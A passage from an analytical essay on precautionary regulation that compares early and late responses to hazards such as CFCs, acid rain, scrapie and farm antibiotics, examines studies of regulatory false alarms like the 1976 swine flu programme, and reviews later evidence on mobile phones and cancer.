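IGSD calls the protection of the ozone layer a "spectacular application" of the precautionary principle. The controls on CFCs prevented cancers and cataracts, and also slowed climate change, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. CHE cites an estimate that the controls avoided emissions equivalent to 215 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne.

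The European Environment Agency nevertheless classed the response to CFCs as late. It dated the warning to 1974 and described what followed as "regulatory neglect" until firm evidence of damage appeared. "Neglect" is unfair to the countries that banned CFC spray cans, but the thirteen years between the warning and the treaty mattered because CFCs last so long. CFC-12, one of the most common, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so roughly 60 per cent of what escaped in 1975 is still in the air.

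The 1987 terms were also too weak to stop CFCs from building up in the air. They required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. In the mid-1980s the air held about 380 parts per trillion of CFC-12, of which about 1 per cent, or 4 parts, broke down each year. The concentration was rising by about 17 parts a year, so emissions must have been adding about 21. To stop the rise, emissions had to fall to 4 parts a year, a cut of about 80 per cent. Halving them would have left the concentration rising by nearly 7 parts a year.

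Governments corrected this fairly quickly. They agreed in 1990 to end production altogether, and in 1992 richer countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. The treaty provided for regular scientific reviews, so research continued alongside the restrictions instead of postponing them. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman welcomed the move towards a complete phase-out but credited "good fortune rather than good judgement". He hoped the problem would end with nobody harmed, but in 2001 the European Environment Agency expected some thousands of extra skin cancers over the next fifty years.

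The response to CFCs was faster than the response to asbestos, but it could have been faster still. Substitutes for many uses already existed in the mid-1970s, and a wider ban then would have made the ozone hole smaller and its recovery earlier.

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The United Nations publishes an assessment of ozone depletion every four years. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next edition is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), a page from NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency.

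A single year reveals little about this trend. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica, and quoted a scientist who estimated that the hole could have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if ozone-destroying chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

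Part of the problem comes from an exemption. The treaty does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would shrink. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, re-examined that assumption. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports their findings: use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes. Together these figures imply emissions about nineteen times what the old assumption would give for the amount used in 2000. At current rates, the leak could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. (That date does not fit the 2040 forecast, so the two probably measure recovery differently.)

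Countries still negotiate over the cost of compliance. Richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones comply, and in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

### Scrapie in the United States and Britain

In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same research on how scrapie spreads and on its possible link with CJD in people. The US Department of Agriculture decided that animals with scrapie should not be used in human or animal food, but Britain's agriculture ministry made no such decision. The European Environment Agency suspected that institutional obstacles explained the difference, but did not say which ones.

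The British ministry's conflict of interest, which later slowed its response to BSE, does not explain why it failed to exclude animals infected with scrapie, because the American department had the same conflict and still excluded them. Cost may be a better explanation. Exclusion would have hurt far fewer farmers in the United States, where vets first found scrapie in 1947 and had been trying to eradicate it since 1952, than in Britain, where it had been widespread for more than two centuries. British officials could also point to generations of people who had eaten infected sheep without apparent harm. Both explanations are plausible, but no document cited in the 2001 report shows that either was decisive.

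It is also unclear how much the American decision achieved. Nobody has shown that people can catch scrapie from sheep, and the origin of BSE remains uncertain. Britain, however, acted first on cattle feed. It banned feeding the remains of cattle and sheep to cattle in 1988, in response to BSE, and the United States did so only in 1997.

### Acid rain in Norway and Britain

Coal-fired power stations release sulphur dioxide, which winds can carry hundreds of kilometres before it falls as acid. By the 1970s, lakes in southern Norway and Sweden were losing their fish. The Norwegian government accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were responsible and that the damage was serious, but the British government did not accept the causal link until 1985.

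Much of the acid came from abroad, including Britain. Norway got nearly all its electricity from hydropower, so it had little to lose by accepting the evidence. Britain relied on coal, and its state-owned electricity industry would have had to pay for any clean-up. Battersea power station in London had washed sulphur out of its smoke in the 1930s, but the technology was expensive.

The European Environment Agency noted that British officials doubted results from other countries, and it judged some British attempts to refute those results poorly substantiated. It thought it would not be surprising if the uneven balance of costs and benefits had influenced the officials. The timing gives this some support, because the two sides came to see acid emissions as a shared problem only after people realised how badly air pollution was damaging buildings in Britain. The officials also had legitimate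 reasons for doubt, since soils and forestry affect a lake's acidity too.

Norway's quick acceptance of the warning did not save its lakes, because cutting the pollution was up to the countries producing it. In 1985 a group of European governments and Canada agreed to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent. Britain refused to join them, though it announced the following year that it would fit cleaning equipment to some of its power stations. The comparison is therefore better evidence about who believes a warning than about who can act on it.

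### Antibiotics in Swedish farming

After the Swann committee's warning about resistant bacteria in 1969, Britain restricted growth promoters that were important in human medicine but allowed others.

Not everyone thought even that was necessary. OHE's *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry* (1969), from a research office that the British drug industry had founded, distinguished the danger that treated calves might pass resistant germs to people from the danger that low doses given to promote growth might produce resistance in harmless bacteria. It suggested that the second danger would remain largely theoretical. The distinction was reasonable, but scientists already knew that harmless bacteria can pass resistance to dangerous ones, so the second danger deserved more attention.

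In Sweden the debate continued, and in the early 1980s the national farmers' union adopted its own policy on antibiotics and asked the government to ban their use as growth promoters. Parliament did so in 1986, before any other country. Antibiotic resistance was only part of the reason. Consumers were also worried about drug residues in meat, so Sweden was acting partly on a different concern, not just on a more careful reading of the same evidence.

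Swedish farmers also had ways to manage without the drugs. According to FAO, the UN's food and agriculture organisation, chicken producers used about two tonnes of the antibiotic virginiamycin in 1987 to treat necrotic enteritis, a bacterial disease of the gut. They then reduced the protein in the feed and added fibre, coarse grain and enzymes. In 1988 they needed only 100 kg of a type of penicillin, and later almost none. The substitution was not complete, because the birds still received antiparasitic drugs, which also suppress the bacterium. Most specialist beef producers had given up growth promoters before the ban because they had seen no benefit from them.

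When Sweden joined the European Union in 1995, it needed an exemption from EU rules to keep its ban on antibacterial growth promoters in animal feed. A Swedish government commission concluded in *Antimicrobial feed additives* that the benefits of these additives did not outweigh the risks. The EU banned one growth promoter in 1997, four more in 1999 and the rest in 2006, twenty years after Sweden did.

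In Farmers Weekly's *NOAH doubts Swedes' motives for antibiotic ban* (1998), Bill Hird, chairman of the British animal-medicines trade body, said some saw Sweden's campaign for an EU-wide ban as an attempt to protect its own expensive farming. That motive could help explain the campaign, since Swedish farmers by then had to compete with EU producers who still used the drugs, but it cannot explain Sweden's own 1986 ban, which came before it joined the EU.

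The early results of the wider ban were mixed. *The European ban on growth-promoting antibiotics and emerging consequences* (2003) found that, three years after the bans of 1999, the only effect on people had been less resistance in the gut bacteria of healthy carriers. Animal health had deteriorated, including more diarrhoea. The ban was meant to reduce resistance, and three years is a short time to judge it, but the finding did not show that fewer people became ill.

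### The Broad Street pump

The parish guardians closed the Broad Street pump in London a day after John Snow recommended doing so, by far the quickest response of the five cases. Their own residents were dying, and they did not need to believe Snow's theory to act. An official medical inquiry rejected the theory the following year. Other pumps stood nearby, so if Snow had been wrong, people would only have had to walk further for water.

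Historians doubt that closing the well did much to end the outbreak. The outbreak began on 31 August 1854 and was at its worst in the first days of September. By the time the guardians removed the pump handle on 8 September, most of the residents had fled and far fewer people were falling ill. Snow admitted in his 1855 account that nobody could tell whether the well was still infectious when it closed.

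The closure may still have prevented a second outbreak. Henry Whitehead, a local curate who at first disbelieved Snow, traced the probable source to a leaking cesspool beside the well. A mother had washed her sick baby's nappies and emptied the water into the cesspool. The baby's father fell ill with cholera on the day the pump handle was removed. If the pump had stayed open, people could have drunk water newly contaminated by his waste.

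### Which conditions recur

| Case | Who bore the harm | Who bore the cost | Who decided | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | People everywhere, including the producing countries | Chemical companies and their customers | Governments, by treaty | Ready for sprays, in development for cooling |
| Scrapie | Possibly consumers, in both countries | Sheep farmers, with far fewer infected flocks in the United States | Agriculture departments in both countries | Healthy animals, in both countries |
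| Acid rain | Norway at home; for Britain, mostly people abroad | Little for Norway; the power industry in Britain | National governments | Cleaner fuel and smoke-washing, at a high price |
| Antibiotics | The public, in all countries | Farmers, who in Sweden asked for the ban | Parliament in Sweden; governments and later the EU elsewhere | Better feed and husbandry |
| Broad Street pump | Local residents | The same residents, who had to walk further | Parish guardians | Other pumps |

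The most common condition in these cases is that whoever had to act, or the people they answered to, had little to lose by acting. This fits the pump, the American ban on spray cans and all three pairs of countries, although for scrapie it is an inference from the number of infected flocks. It also agrees with the histories of cod and leaded petrol, where early action would have been expensive for people with influence.

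The evidence is weaker that having victims nearby led to earlier action. It helps explain the response to acid rain and perhaps to the pump, but the people at risk from scrapie and resistant bacteria also lived in the countries that acted more slowly.

Substitutes existed in every case, but they were generally available to both countries in a pair, so they cannot explain why one moved first. The best evidence that they matter comes from CFCs, which the United States banned in sprays nine years before it agreed to limit them in uses where they were harder to replace. Leaded petrol shows that a substitute is not enough when the companies that would have to adopt it expect to earn less from it.

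None of the three pairs supports the idea that independent regulators act sooner. The scrapie decisions came from two departments with the same conflict of interest. The Montreal Protocol also suggests that divided responsibility does not by itself determine how quickly governments act, because two dozen of them agreed to it within about two years of the discovery of the ozone hole.

Three pairs are very little evidence for any of this. A condition that had no influence, and was equally likely to favour either country, would still fit the expected pattern in all three pairs one time in eight. If the four conditions in the table were independent, the chance that at least one would fit all three pairs by luck would be 1 − (7/8)<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent.

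## How often regulators acted on false alarms

Governments that act before scientists have proof will sometimes act on a warning that turns out to be wrong. While preparing the 2001 report, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but left the subject out because they received none they considered suitable. Critics of the precautionary principle had published many examples, though, and a few years later three researchers collected 88 of them and checked how many were in fact false alarms.

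### Sorting the 88 cases

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner accepted only four of 88 alleged false alarms as real in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their chapter in the 2013 volume, that the team searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books. Their table cites *Facts Versus Fears*, a 1998 collection of "unfounded health scares" by Lieberman and Kwon, for 28 of the 88.

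The team then compared each allegation with reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and if those were also missing, articles in scientific journals.

A case had to pass two tests to count as a regulatory false positive. First, regulators must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Paying for research or putting a chemical on a list of concerns did not count. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. High confidence starts at 67 per cent on the scale used, which comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. If experts thought a banned product 60 per cent likely to be harmless, the ban would not count as a false positive. Like the figures on Gee's scale of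 proof, these percentages are judgements.

The second test is hard to pass because scientists rarely declare anything safe. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified only one substance as "probably not carcinogenic to humans".

Their list of the 88 cases gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | Reason for the classification | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
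| Real risk | 28 | A hazard existed, and people or wildlife came into contact with it | PCBs, ozone depletion, second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Unresolved ("the jury is still out") | 32 | The evidence was uncertain or in dispute | Mobile phones, genetically modified organisms |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | No regulator acted | Coffee and pancreatic cancer, the MMR vaccine |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics dismissed one danger and overlooked others | Nuclear power, hair dyes |
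| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Regulators acted, and later evidence showed the suspected risk was absent | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Some of the critics' allegations were plainly wrong, including those about PCBs and the ozone layer, but others were partly right. Two American books had claimed that acid rain posed little or no threat in the United States. In 1996 a federal research programme found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid had damaged some very sensitive ones, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Hansen and Tickner therefore classed acid rain as a real risk. The finding shows that there was some danger, but not whether the controls were stricter than it justified.

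Hansen and Tickner begin by describing false positives as both the over-regulation of minor risks and the regulation of non-existent ones, but their definition covers only non-existent risks. They left out over-regulation because people can disagree indefinitely about whether a rule is excessive. However, critics usually complain about both kinds of mistake, and the narrower definition puts "real" risks of very different sizes in the same category, such as the food seasoning monosodium glutamate and PCBs.

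A regulator can respond to a real risk without a ban, as the US Department of Agriculture did with nitrites. Nitrites prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning, in bacon and other cured meat. In the 1970s scientists found that they also react in the body to form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the department ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year after a monitoring programme began, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the cancer-causing chemicals. Lieberman and Kwon called the alarm over nitrites one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

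### The swine flu programme of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. Scientists had seen new strains appear at low levels late in one flu season and return as an epidemic in the next. They believed that no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic.

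Two theories about timing added to the alarm. One was that dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years, which roughly fitted the timing of the outbreak. The other was that big epidemics occurred every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Hansen and Tickner write that the second theory pointed to 1977 and that the outbreak fitted both theories perfectly, but eleven years after 1968 is 1979.

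In March most advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, wanted to vaccinate the whole population as soon as possible. One adviser, wary of injecting foreign material into 200 million people, suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. According to the minutes, the committee never seriously discussed this. By some accounts the CDC's director, Dr Sencer, and a few others considered and rejected the idea during a break because distribution would take too long. Their concern had some basis, since in 1957 doctors had given only about a quarter of the vaccine doses before massive outbreaks began.

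Sencer sent the government a memorandum with four options, none of which was stockpiling the vaccine. He recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and let the states organise the vaccinations. On 24 March President Ford met the country's leading flu experts, who voted unanimously for the plan, though many of them felt he had already decided. Ford asked Congress for $135 million, and it agreed with little debate.

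By then there was some evidence that the virus was mild. British researchers had given it to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary. An American study of monkeys also suggested a mild disease. But six people are too few to settle the question. Even if the virus made one person in three seriously ill, there would be about a 9 per cent chance that none of the six would become seriously ill. The results were a poor reason to cancel the programme, but they strengthened the case for making the vaccine and waiting to use it.

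About 40 million people had received the swine flu vaccine when the CDC suspended the programme in December. By the middle of that month, it had reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. At those rates, vaccinating 40 million people would have caused very roughly 160 to 400 extra cases. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter.

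The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million in compensation, and legal and administrative costs probably brought the cost of the lawsuits to $100 million. The total was therefore around $225 million, or $5 to $6 per person vaccinated.

Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision was wrong, even with hindsight. It was a reasonable financial gamble, since the 1968 pandemic had cost $3.9 billion and a 6 per cent chance of preventing a similar one would have justified the expense. The injuries are harder to defend, because the committee barely considered storing the vaccine, which would have avoided them. But storing it would also have been a gamble, because if the flu had returned as quickly as in 1957, many people would have died before they could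 get an injection.

### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn

The other three mistakes did much less harm. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, after researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think the process that causes the cancer in rats does not occur in people, and regulators eventually dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner consider the label justified at the time, because nobody could have known that only rats would be affected. The label was also a mild precaution, since people could still buy the product.

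Food irradiation uses gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria in food. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed it for wheat, potatoes and canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew permission for the bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The FDA approved no further uses until it allowed irradiated spices in 1983. (The chapter describes this gap as twenty years, but its dates make it about fifteen.)

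The World Health Organization had by then declared food irradiated at doses up to 10 kilograys safe. But the FDA reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five that met 1980 standards and could support a finding of safety on their own, which partly excuses its slowness. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiation's benefits would be more than twice its costs, and that treating a tenth of the country's poultry would save up to $50 million a year. Much of that benefit might have been lost even without regulation, because many shoppers still refused irradiated food after the FDA approved it.

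Hansen and Tickner counted irradiation as a false positive only in relation to consumers' health. They found no comparable evidence that it was safe for workers, and they could not rule out that wider use would increase the threat of terrorism. Yet they rejected other cases for such a narrow focus, including nuclear power, partly because critics who called it safe had ignored radioactive waste. Applying that rule consistently would leave three false positives instead of four. If they had instead judged every case on the specific danger that critics disputed, some of the seven in the "too narrow" category might have qualified.

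The fourth case concerned Southern corn leaf blight, a disease that badly damaged the American crop in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture expected another severe outbreak the next year and decided to have more corn planted. The blight did return but caused much less damage, probably because of the weather.

Two of the four mistakes were responses to natural threats, and regulators did not take a useful product off the market in either. Critics of precaution mostly worry about losing useful technologies, and the study's only evidence for that worry is the other two cases, irradiation and a warning label.

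The conclusion to the 2013 report argues that regulators can correct a false alarm by lifting the restriction. The mistakes over flu and corn became obvious within a year or so, because the epidemic never came and the blight was mild. The mistakes about products took much longer to correct, since scientists first had to work out what happened in rats or go through hundreds of feeding studies. The conclusion also lists some benefits of the false alarms, including a national system for tracking disease, research into Guillain-Barré syndrome and an opening for rival sweeteners. But governments could have paid for the research and the tracking system without vaccinating 40 million people.

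### What the unresolved cases could change

Four of the 88 cases, less than 5 per cent, were false alarms, but most of the other 84 were not confirmed hazards. The largest group is the 32 unresolved cases, and the share of false alarms depends heavily on how they turn out. The next table leaves out the 24 cases in the three smaller categories.

| Assumption about the 32 unresolved cases | False | Real | Share that was false |
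|---|---|---|---|
| All prove real | 4 | 60 | 6% |
| Left out | 4 | 28 | 12.5% |
| Half prove false | 20 | 44 | 31% |
| All prove false | 36 | 28 | 56% |

The last row is an upper limit, and the true figure is probably lower. The team classed a case as unresolved if the evidence was in doubt, whether or not a regulator had acted. One of the 32 unresolved cases is the suggestion that nightlights cause leukaemia, which, if wrong, is probably an unregulated false alarm. The evidence for some unresolved cases also looks stronger than the label implies. For example, the list includes BSE and its human form, although the 2001 report had treated BSE as an established hazard.

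Even if scientists settled all 88 cases, researchers could not use them to work out how often precautionary measures are mistaken. The list includes only cases that critics complained about, and regulators had done nothing in at least eleven of them. To measure the error rate, researchers would need a list of precautionary measures that were not chosen for being controversial, and would then have to find out how many were mistaken.

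Suppose regulators had taken 1,000 precautionary measures and critics had attacked 88 of them. If the four confirmed mistakes were the only ones, the error rate would be 0.4 per cent. If another 60 mistakes had gone unnoticed among the other 912 measures, it would be 6.4 per cent. Critics look for the worst examples, so mistakes should be more common on their list than among the other measures. But once a product has left the market, few people have a reason to pay for studies that might show it was safe, so some mistakes may never be discovered.

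Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are rare compared with false negatives. They may well be right, but nobody has counted both kinds of error in the same set of decisions. The 2001 report's editors chose their fourteen cases because the harm was well established, and the 88 alleged false alarms came from people who wanted to show that regulators overreact.

Hansen and Tickner suggest several reasons they found so few genuine mistakes. One is that companies deliberately accuse regulators of overreacting, which would fill the literature with weak examples. Another is that governments already try hard to avoid false positives. Courts review new rules, agencies have to compare costs with benefits, and American rule-making has slowed since the 1970s.

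The second explanation weakens the case for applying precaution more widely. If regulators made few mistakes because they demanded strong evidence, we can learn little from their record about what would happen if they demanded less. Suppose a regulator acts on what Gee called a "scientific suspicion of risk" and restricts every product that experts think has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the experts' estimates are accurate, four out of five of those restrictions will be false positives. That might still be a good policy, depending on how much harm each kind of error does, but false positives would no longer be rare. Hansen and colleagues therefore went further than their evidence when they concluded in 2007 that concern about false positives is not a reasonable argument against future use of the precautionary principle.

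### Cox's criticism and the authors' reply

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called testing precaution against past cases an excellent idea but objected to the team's method. He thought they had labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" although nobody had demonstrated harm. That would explain why they found so few false positives.

Cox listed several weak reasons for calling a risk real. One was that a company had contaminated its own product, which seems to refer to the benzene found in Perrier bottled water. Benzene causes leukaemia in workers who breathe enough of it, but this does not show that the traces in a bottle of water would have harmed anyone. Another was that scientists did not know of a safe level of exposure. A third was an assumption that children swallowed soil contaminated with dioxin, a toxic chemical. Cox also objected to treating statistical associations,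 some of them ambiguous, as proof of causation.

In his most important example, regulators who are unsure how dangerous a chemical is often calculate the highest risk that the data allow. They might estimate up to ten extra cancers per million people when the true number could be zero. This is a sensible way to set a limit, but the estimate is not evidence that the risk exists. If researchers later cite it to show that the regulator was right to act, their argument is circular, because the estimate rests on the regulator's own cautious assumptions.

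Hansen and his co-authors published a response in the same journal. In their 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might classify some cases differently, especially those on the border between "unresolved" and "false positive". They say they made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat the analysis, and that they remain confident because they examined so many cases.

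A large number of cases limits the effect of occasional classification errors, but not of criteria that are consistently biased in one direction. The chapter does not address Cox's examples, and it refers readers to Hansen's 2004 master's thesis for the reasoning behind each classification. If a quarter of the 28 "real" risks were false positives, 11 of the 32 settled cases, or 34 per cent, would be false positives. Cox's abstract does not estimate how many cases his criticism affects. It would have to affect many for false positives to outnumber real risks, since the list also includes well-established hazards such as PCBs and second-hand smoke.

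### MMR and alarms that regulators resisted

One of the most damaging false alarms on the list, about the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), is not among the four. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues suggested in a *Lancet* study of twelve children that the vaccine might be linked to autism and bowel problems. Their evidence for the autism link was that parents or doctors remembered the first signs appearing within two weeks of vaccination. Large studies found no association, and in 2004 ten of the authors withdrew their support for the suggestion.

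Hansen and Tickner agree that the evidence does not support a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. They classed MMR as an unregulated alarm because no health agency restricted the vaccine and agencies around the world kept recommending it. Many British parents refused it anyway, and vaccination rates fell before starting to recover by 2003. A mumps outbreak followed in England and Wales, but the health department attributed it mainly to young adults having missed the vaccination programme when it began in 1988.

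The classification is fair if the question is whether regulators overreact. The MMR case counts in their favour, because they resisted an alarm that frightened much of the public. But a count of regulators' mistakes leaves out most of the harm that false alarms can do when parents, shoppers and companies act on them. It would not include, for example, a manufacturer that withdraws a safe product for fear of lawsuits.

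The Scientific Alliance, a group hostile to the EU's use of precaution, made a similar objection in a critique that Cambridge Network published. It pointed out that, under Hansen and Tickner's definition, an environmental group's campaign can be a false positive only if a regulator acts on it. The Alliance also said that a significant number of children caught dangerous diseases because of the MMR scare, but it gave no figures, and it wrongly stated that Hansen and Tickner had listed MMR as unresolved.

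The exclusion also makes the comparison with missed hazards uneven. The European reports criticise governments for failing to regulate, but also doctors for prescribing DES and companies for hiding evidence. A fair comparison would also include false alarms that doctors, companies and the public acted on.

### Warnings that reached the news

In *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist at Syracuse University, used a different set of cases to study whether people could tell true warnings from false ones early on. He examined 31 health warnings from an earlier collection by Edward Lawless, whose team had identified more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about technology alarmed part of the public. The team chose 45 for detailed study and intended the sample to be representative, but followed no strict criteria and left out dangers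 at work. Mazur's cases included asbestos, DDT, thalidomide and oral contraceptives, according to Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004).

With about thirty more years of evidence, Mazur judged 18 of the warnings true and 13 (42 per cent) false, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book in *Resources*. The 31 cases were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the margin of error would run from roughly 25 to 60 per cent.

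Much of the difference between this result and the European study's four in 88 comes from what the researchers counted. Mazur counted all false warnings, including those no regulator acted on. If all eleven of Hansen and Tickner's unregulated alarms were false, their list would contain 15 false alarms among 43 cases, or 35 per cent, again leaving out the unresolved cases.

The researchers also differed in how readily they called an alarm false. In 1959 Americans were warned that cranberries contained a weedkiller suspected of causing cancer. Resources calls that alarm false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unresolved. They also list electromagnetic fields as unresolved, but according to the summary of Mazur's book, research does not support the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia. Neither approach is obviously wrong, but someone who waits for near-certainty before dismissing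 a warning will find fewer false alarms.

Mazur also found some early signs of whether a warning would prove true. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Warnings were also more reliable when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. The amount of publicity a warning received did not indicate whether it was true.

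These signs are only a rough guide, because they come from 31 cases classified by one researcher. Rachel Carson's warning about DDT in *Silent Spring* fits them poorly, since she was not working as a research scientist and her readers still remembered the cranberry scare. The signs may be even less useful for hazards at work. Lucy Deane, who gave the first warning about asbestos, was a government inspector, so Mazur's first sign would have counted against her warning. Lawless's team would also have left it out of their collection.

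## How the 2013 report's warnings about newer technologies have fared

Mazur and the false-alarm researchers judged old warnings after decades of further research. The 2013 volume also warns about technologies whose risks were still disputed when it was published: mobile phones, bisphenol A, neonicotinoid pesticides, genetically modified crops and nanomaterials. Readers can now compare these warnings with later evidence. Hansen and Tickner classed several of these subjects as unresolved in their list of 88 cases. They also classed Teflon as unresolved, and the evidence on it has changed a great deal since.

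### Mobile phones and brain tumours

In May 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic", two steps below its category for established carcinogens. Its experts relied mainly on two sets of studies that compared how much people with brain tumours and similar people without them said they had used a phone. The Swedish oncologist Lennart Hardell led one set. The other, Interphone, covered 13 countries and cost nearly €20 million, of which the phone industry paid €5.5 million.

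Hardell was also the lead author of the 2013 chapter, *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, written with Carlberg and Gee, so he was partly judging his own research. The chapter reported that Swedes who had used a mobile phone for more than ten years had about 2.5 times the normal risk of glioma, an often fatal brain tumour. Interphone found a clear increase only among the heaviest users, whose risk was 40 per cent higher. They had spent at least 1,640 hours on the phone, or about half an hour a day for ten years. Interphone's scientists argued for four years over whether the increase was real. Some of the study's national results suggested that phones protected people from tumours, which probably means that the method was biased.

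The European Environment Agency had issued its own warning in 2007. Two years later it called the evidence "very limited, and much contested" but stronger than before, and advised people to text or use hands-free sets. It also asked for warning labels, new exposure limits and more research, possibly funded by a small levy on phones.

Patients looking for a cause for their illness may overestimate how much they used a phone. Hardell and his colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it, but a safer method is to ask people about their phone use before any of them falls ill. Oxford Population Health reported a British study of this kind, which followed about 776,000 women and found no more brain tumours among phone users than among other women. However, only 18 per cent of the users talked for half an hour or more a week, so the study is weak evidence about people who talk that long every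 day.

The World Health Organization surveyed experts in 2018 to decide which possible effects of radio waves to review first, according to *Spotlight on "The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk"* (2025), a commentary by Germany's radiation protection office (BfS). The resulting review of the most-studied cancers appeared in September 2024. Eleven investigators from ten countries examined 63 studies published between 1994 and 2022, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *No link between mobile phones and brain cancer, WHO review confirms*. They found no increase in brain cancer, even among people who had used phones for more than ten years. Their combined estimate of phone users' risk of glioma was 1.01 times the normal risk (confidence interval 0.89 to 1.13).

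Ken Karipidis of the Australian radiation agency ARPANSA, who led the review, said his team had far more data than the cancer agency had used for its classification (ARPANSA, 2024). The team had "moderate certainty" that phones do not cause brain tumours, but was less sure about exposure at work and children's exposure from sources such as transmitters (Bradbury, *The Effect of Exposure to Radiofrequency Fields on Cancer Risk*). A companion review covers less-studied cancers, including those of the blood and thyroid (Karipidis, 2025).

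Cancer statistics also count against a large effect. If 60 per cent of adults have used a phone for more than ten years and their risk of glioma is 2.5 times normal, there should be 90 per cent more new cases (0.6 × 1.5), and no such rise has occurred. Interphone's result is harder to rule out this way, because if a tenth of adults have a risk 40 per cent above normal, the total rises by only 4 per cent. Hardell and his colleagues treated such statistics unevenly, dismissing flat Swedish figures partly because the cancer register missed cases, but quoting a 40 per cent rise in brain and nervous-system tumours among Danish men without similar doubts.

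Whether phone radiation can cause cancer is still an open question, partly because of experiments on animals. A second review for the World Health Organization, published in April 2025, found good evidence that radio waves cause some tumours in male rats. Microwave News (2025) quotes Ron Melnick, who chairs a group of scientists critical of the current exposure limits, as saying it is now clear that phone radiation can cause cancer in animals. But the American experiment behind much of this evidence exposed the rats' whole bodies for about nine hours a day, and the exposed males lived longer than the unexposed ones. Another critique, *The WHO-commissioned systematic reviews on health effects of radiofrequency radiation*, argues that the reviews "provide no assurance of safety" and that the exposure limits lack scientific credibility.

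The cancer agency had not changed its classification by the time of the 2024 review, although an advisory group had recommended in 2020 that it look again, according to Quartz. In September 2026 the American health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., opened an inquiry to "identify gaps in our knowledge". IFLScience's *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026) expressed doubt that it would add much. Pappas notes in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* that low-quality studies have plagued the field. The doubled or tripled risks in the 2013 chapter now look very unlikely, though a small risk for the heaviest users remains possible.

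### Bisphenol A

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic, and the linings of food cans. In the 1930s, British scientists looking for a drug found that BPA imitates the hormone oestrogen. The same team later discovered DES, which was much more potent. In 1993, scientists at Stanford University discovered by accident that small amounts of BPA leak from polycarbonate, when their laboratory dishes contaminated an experiment.

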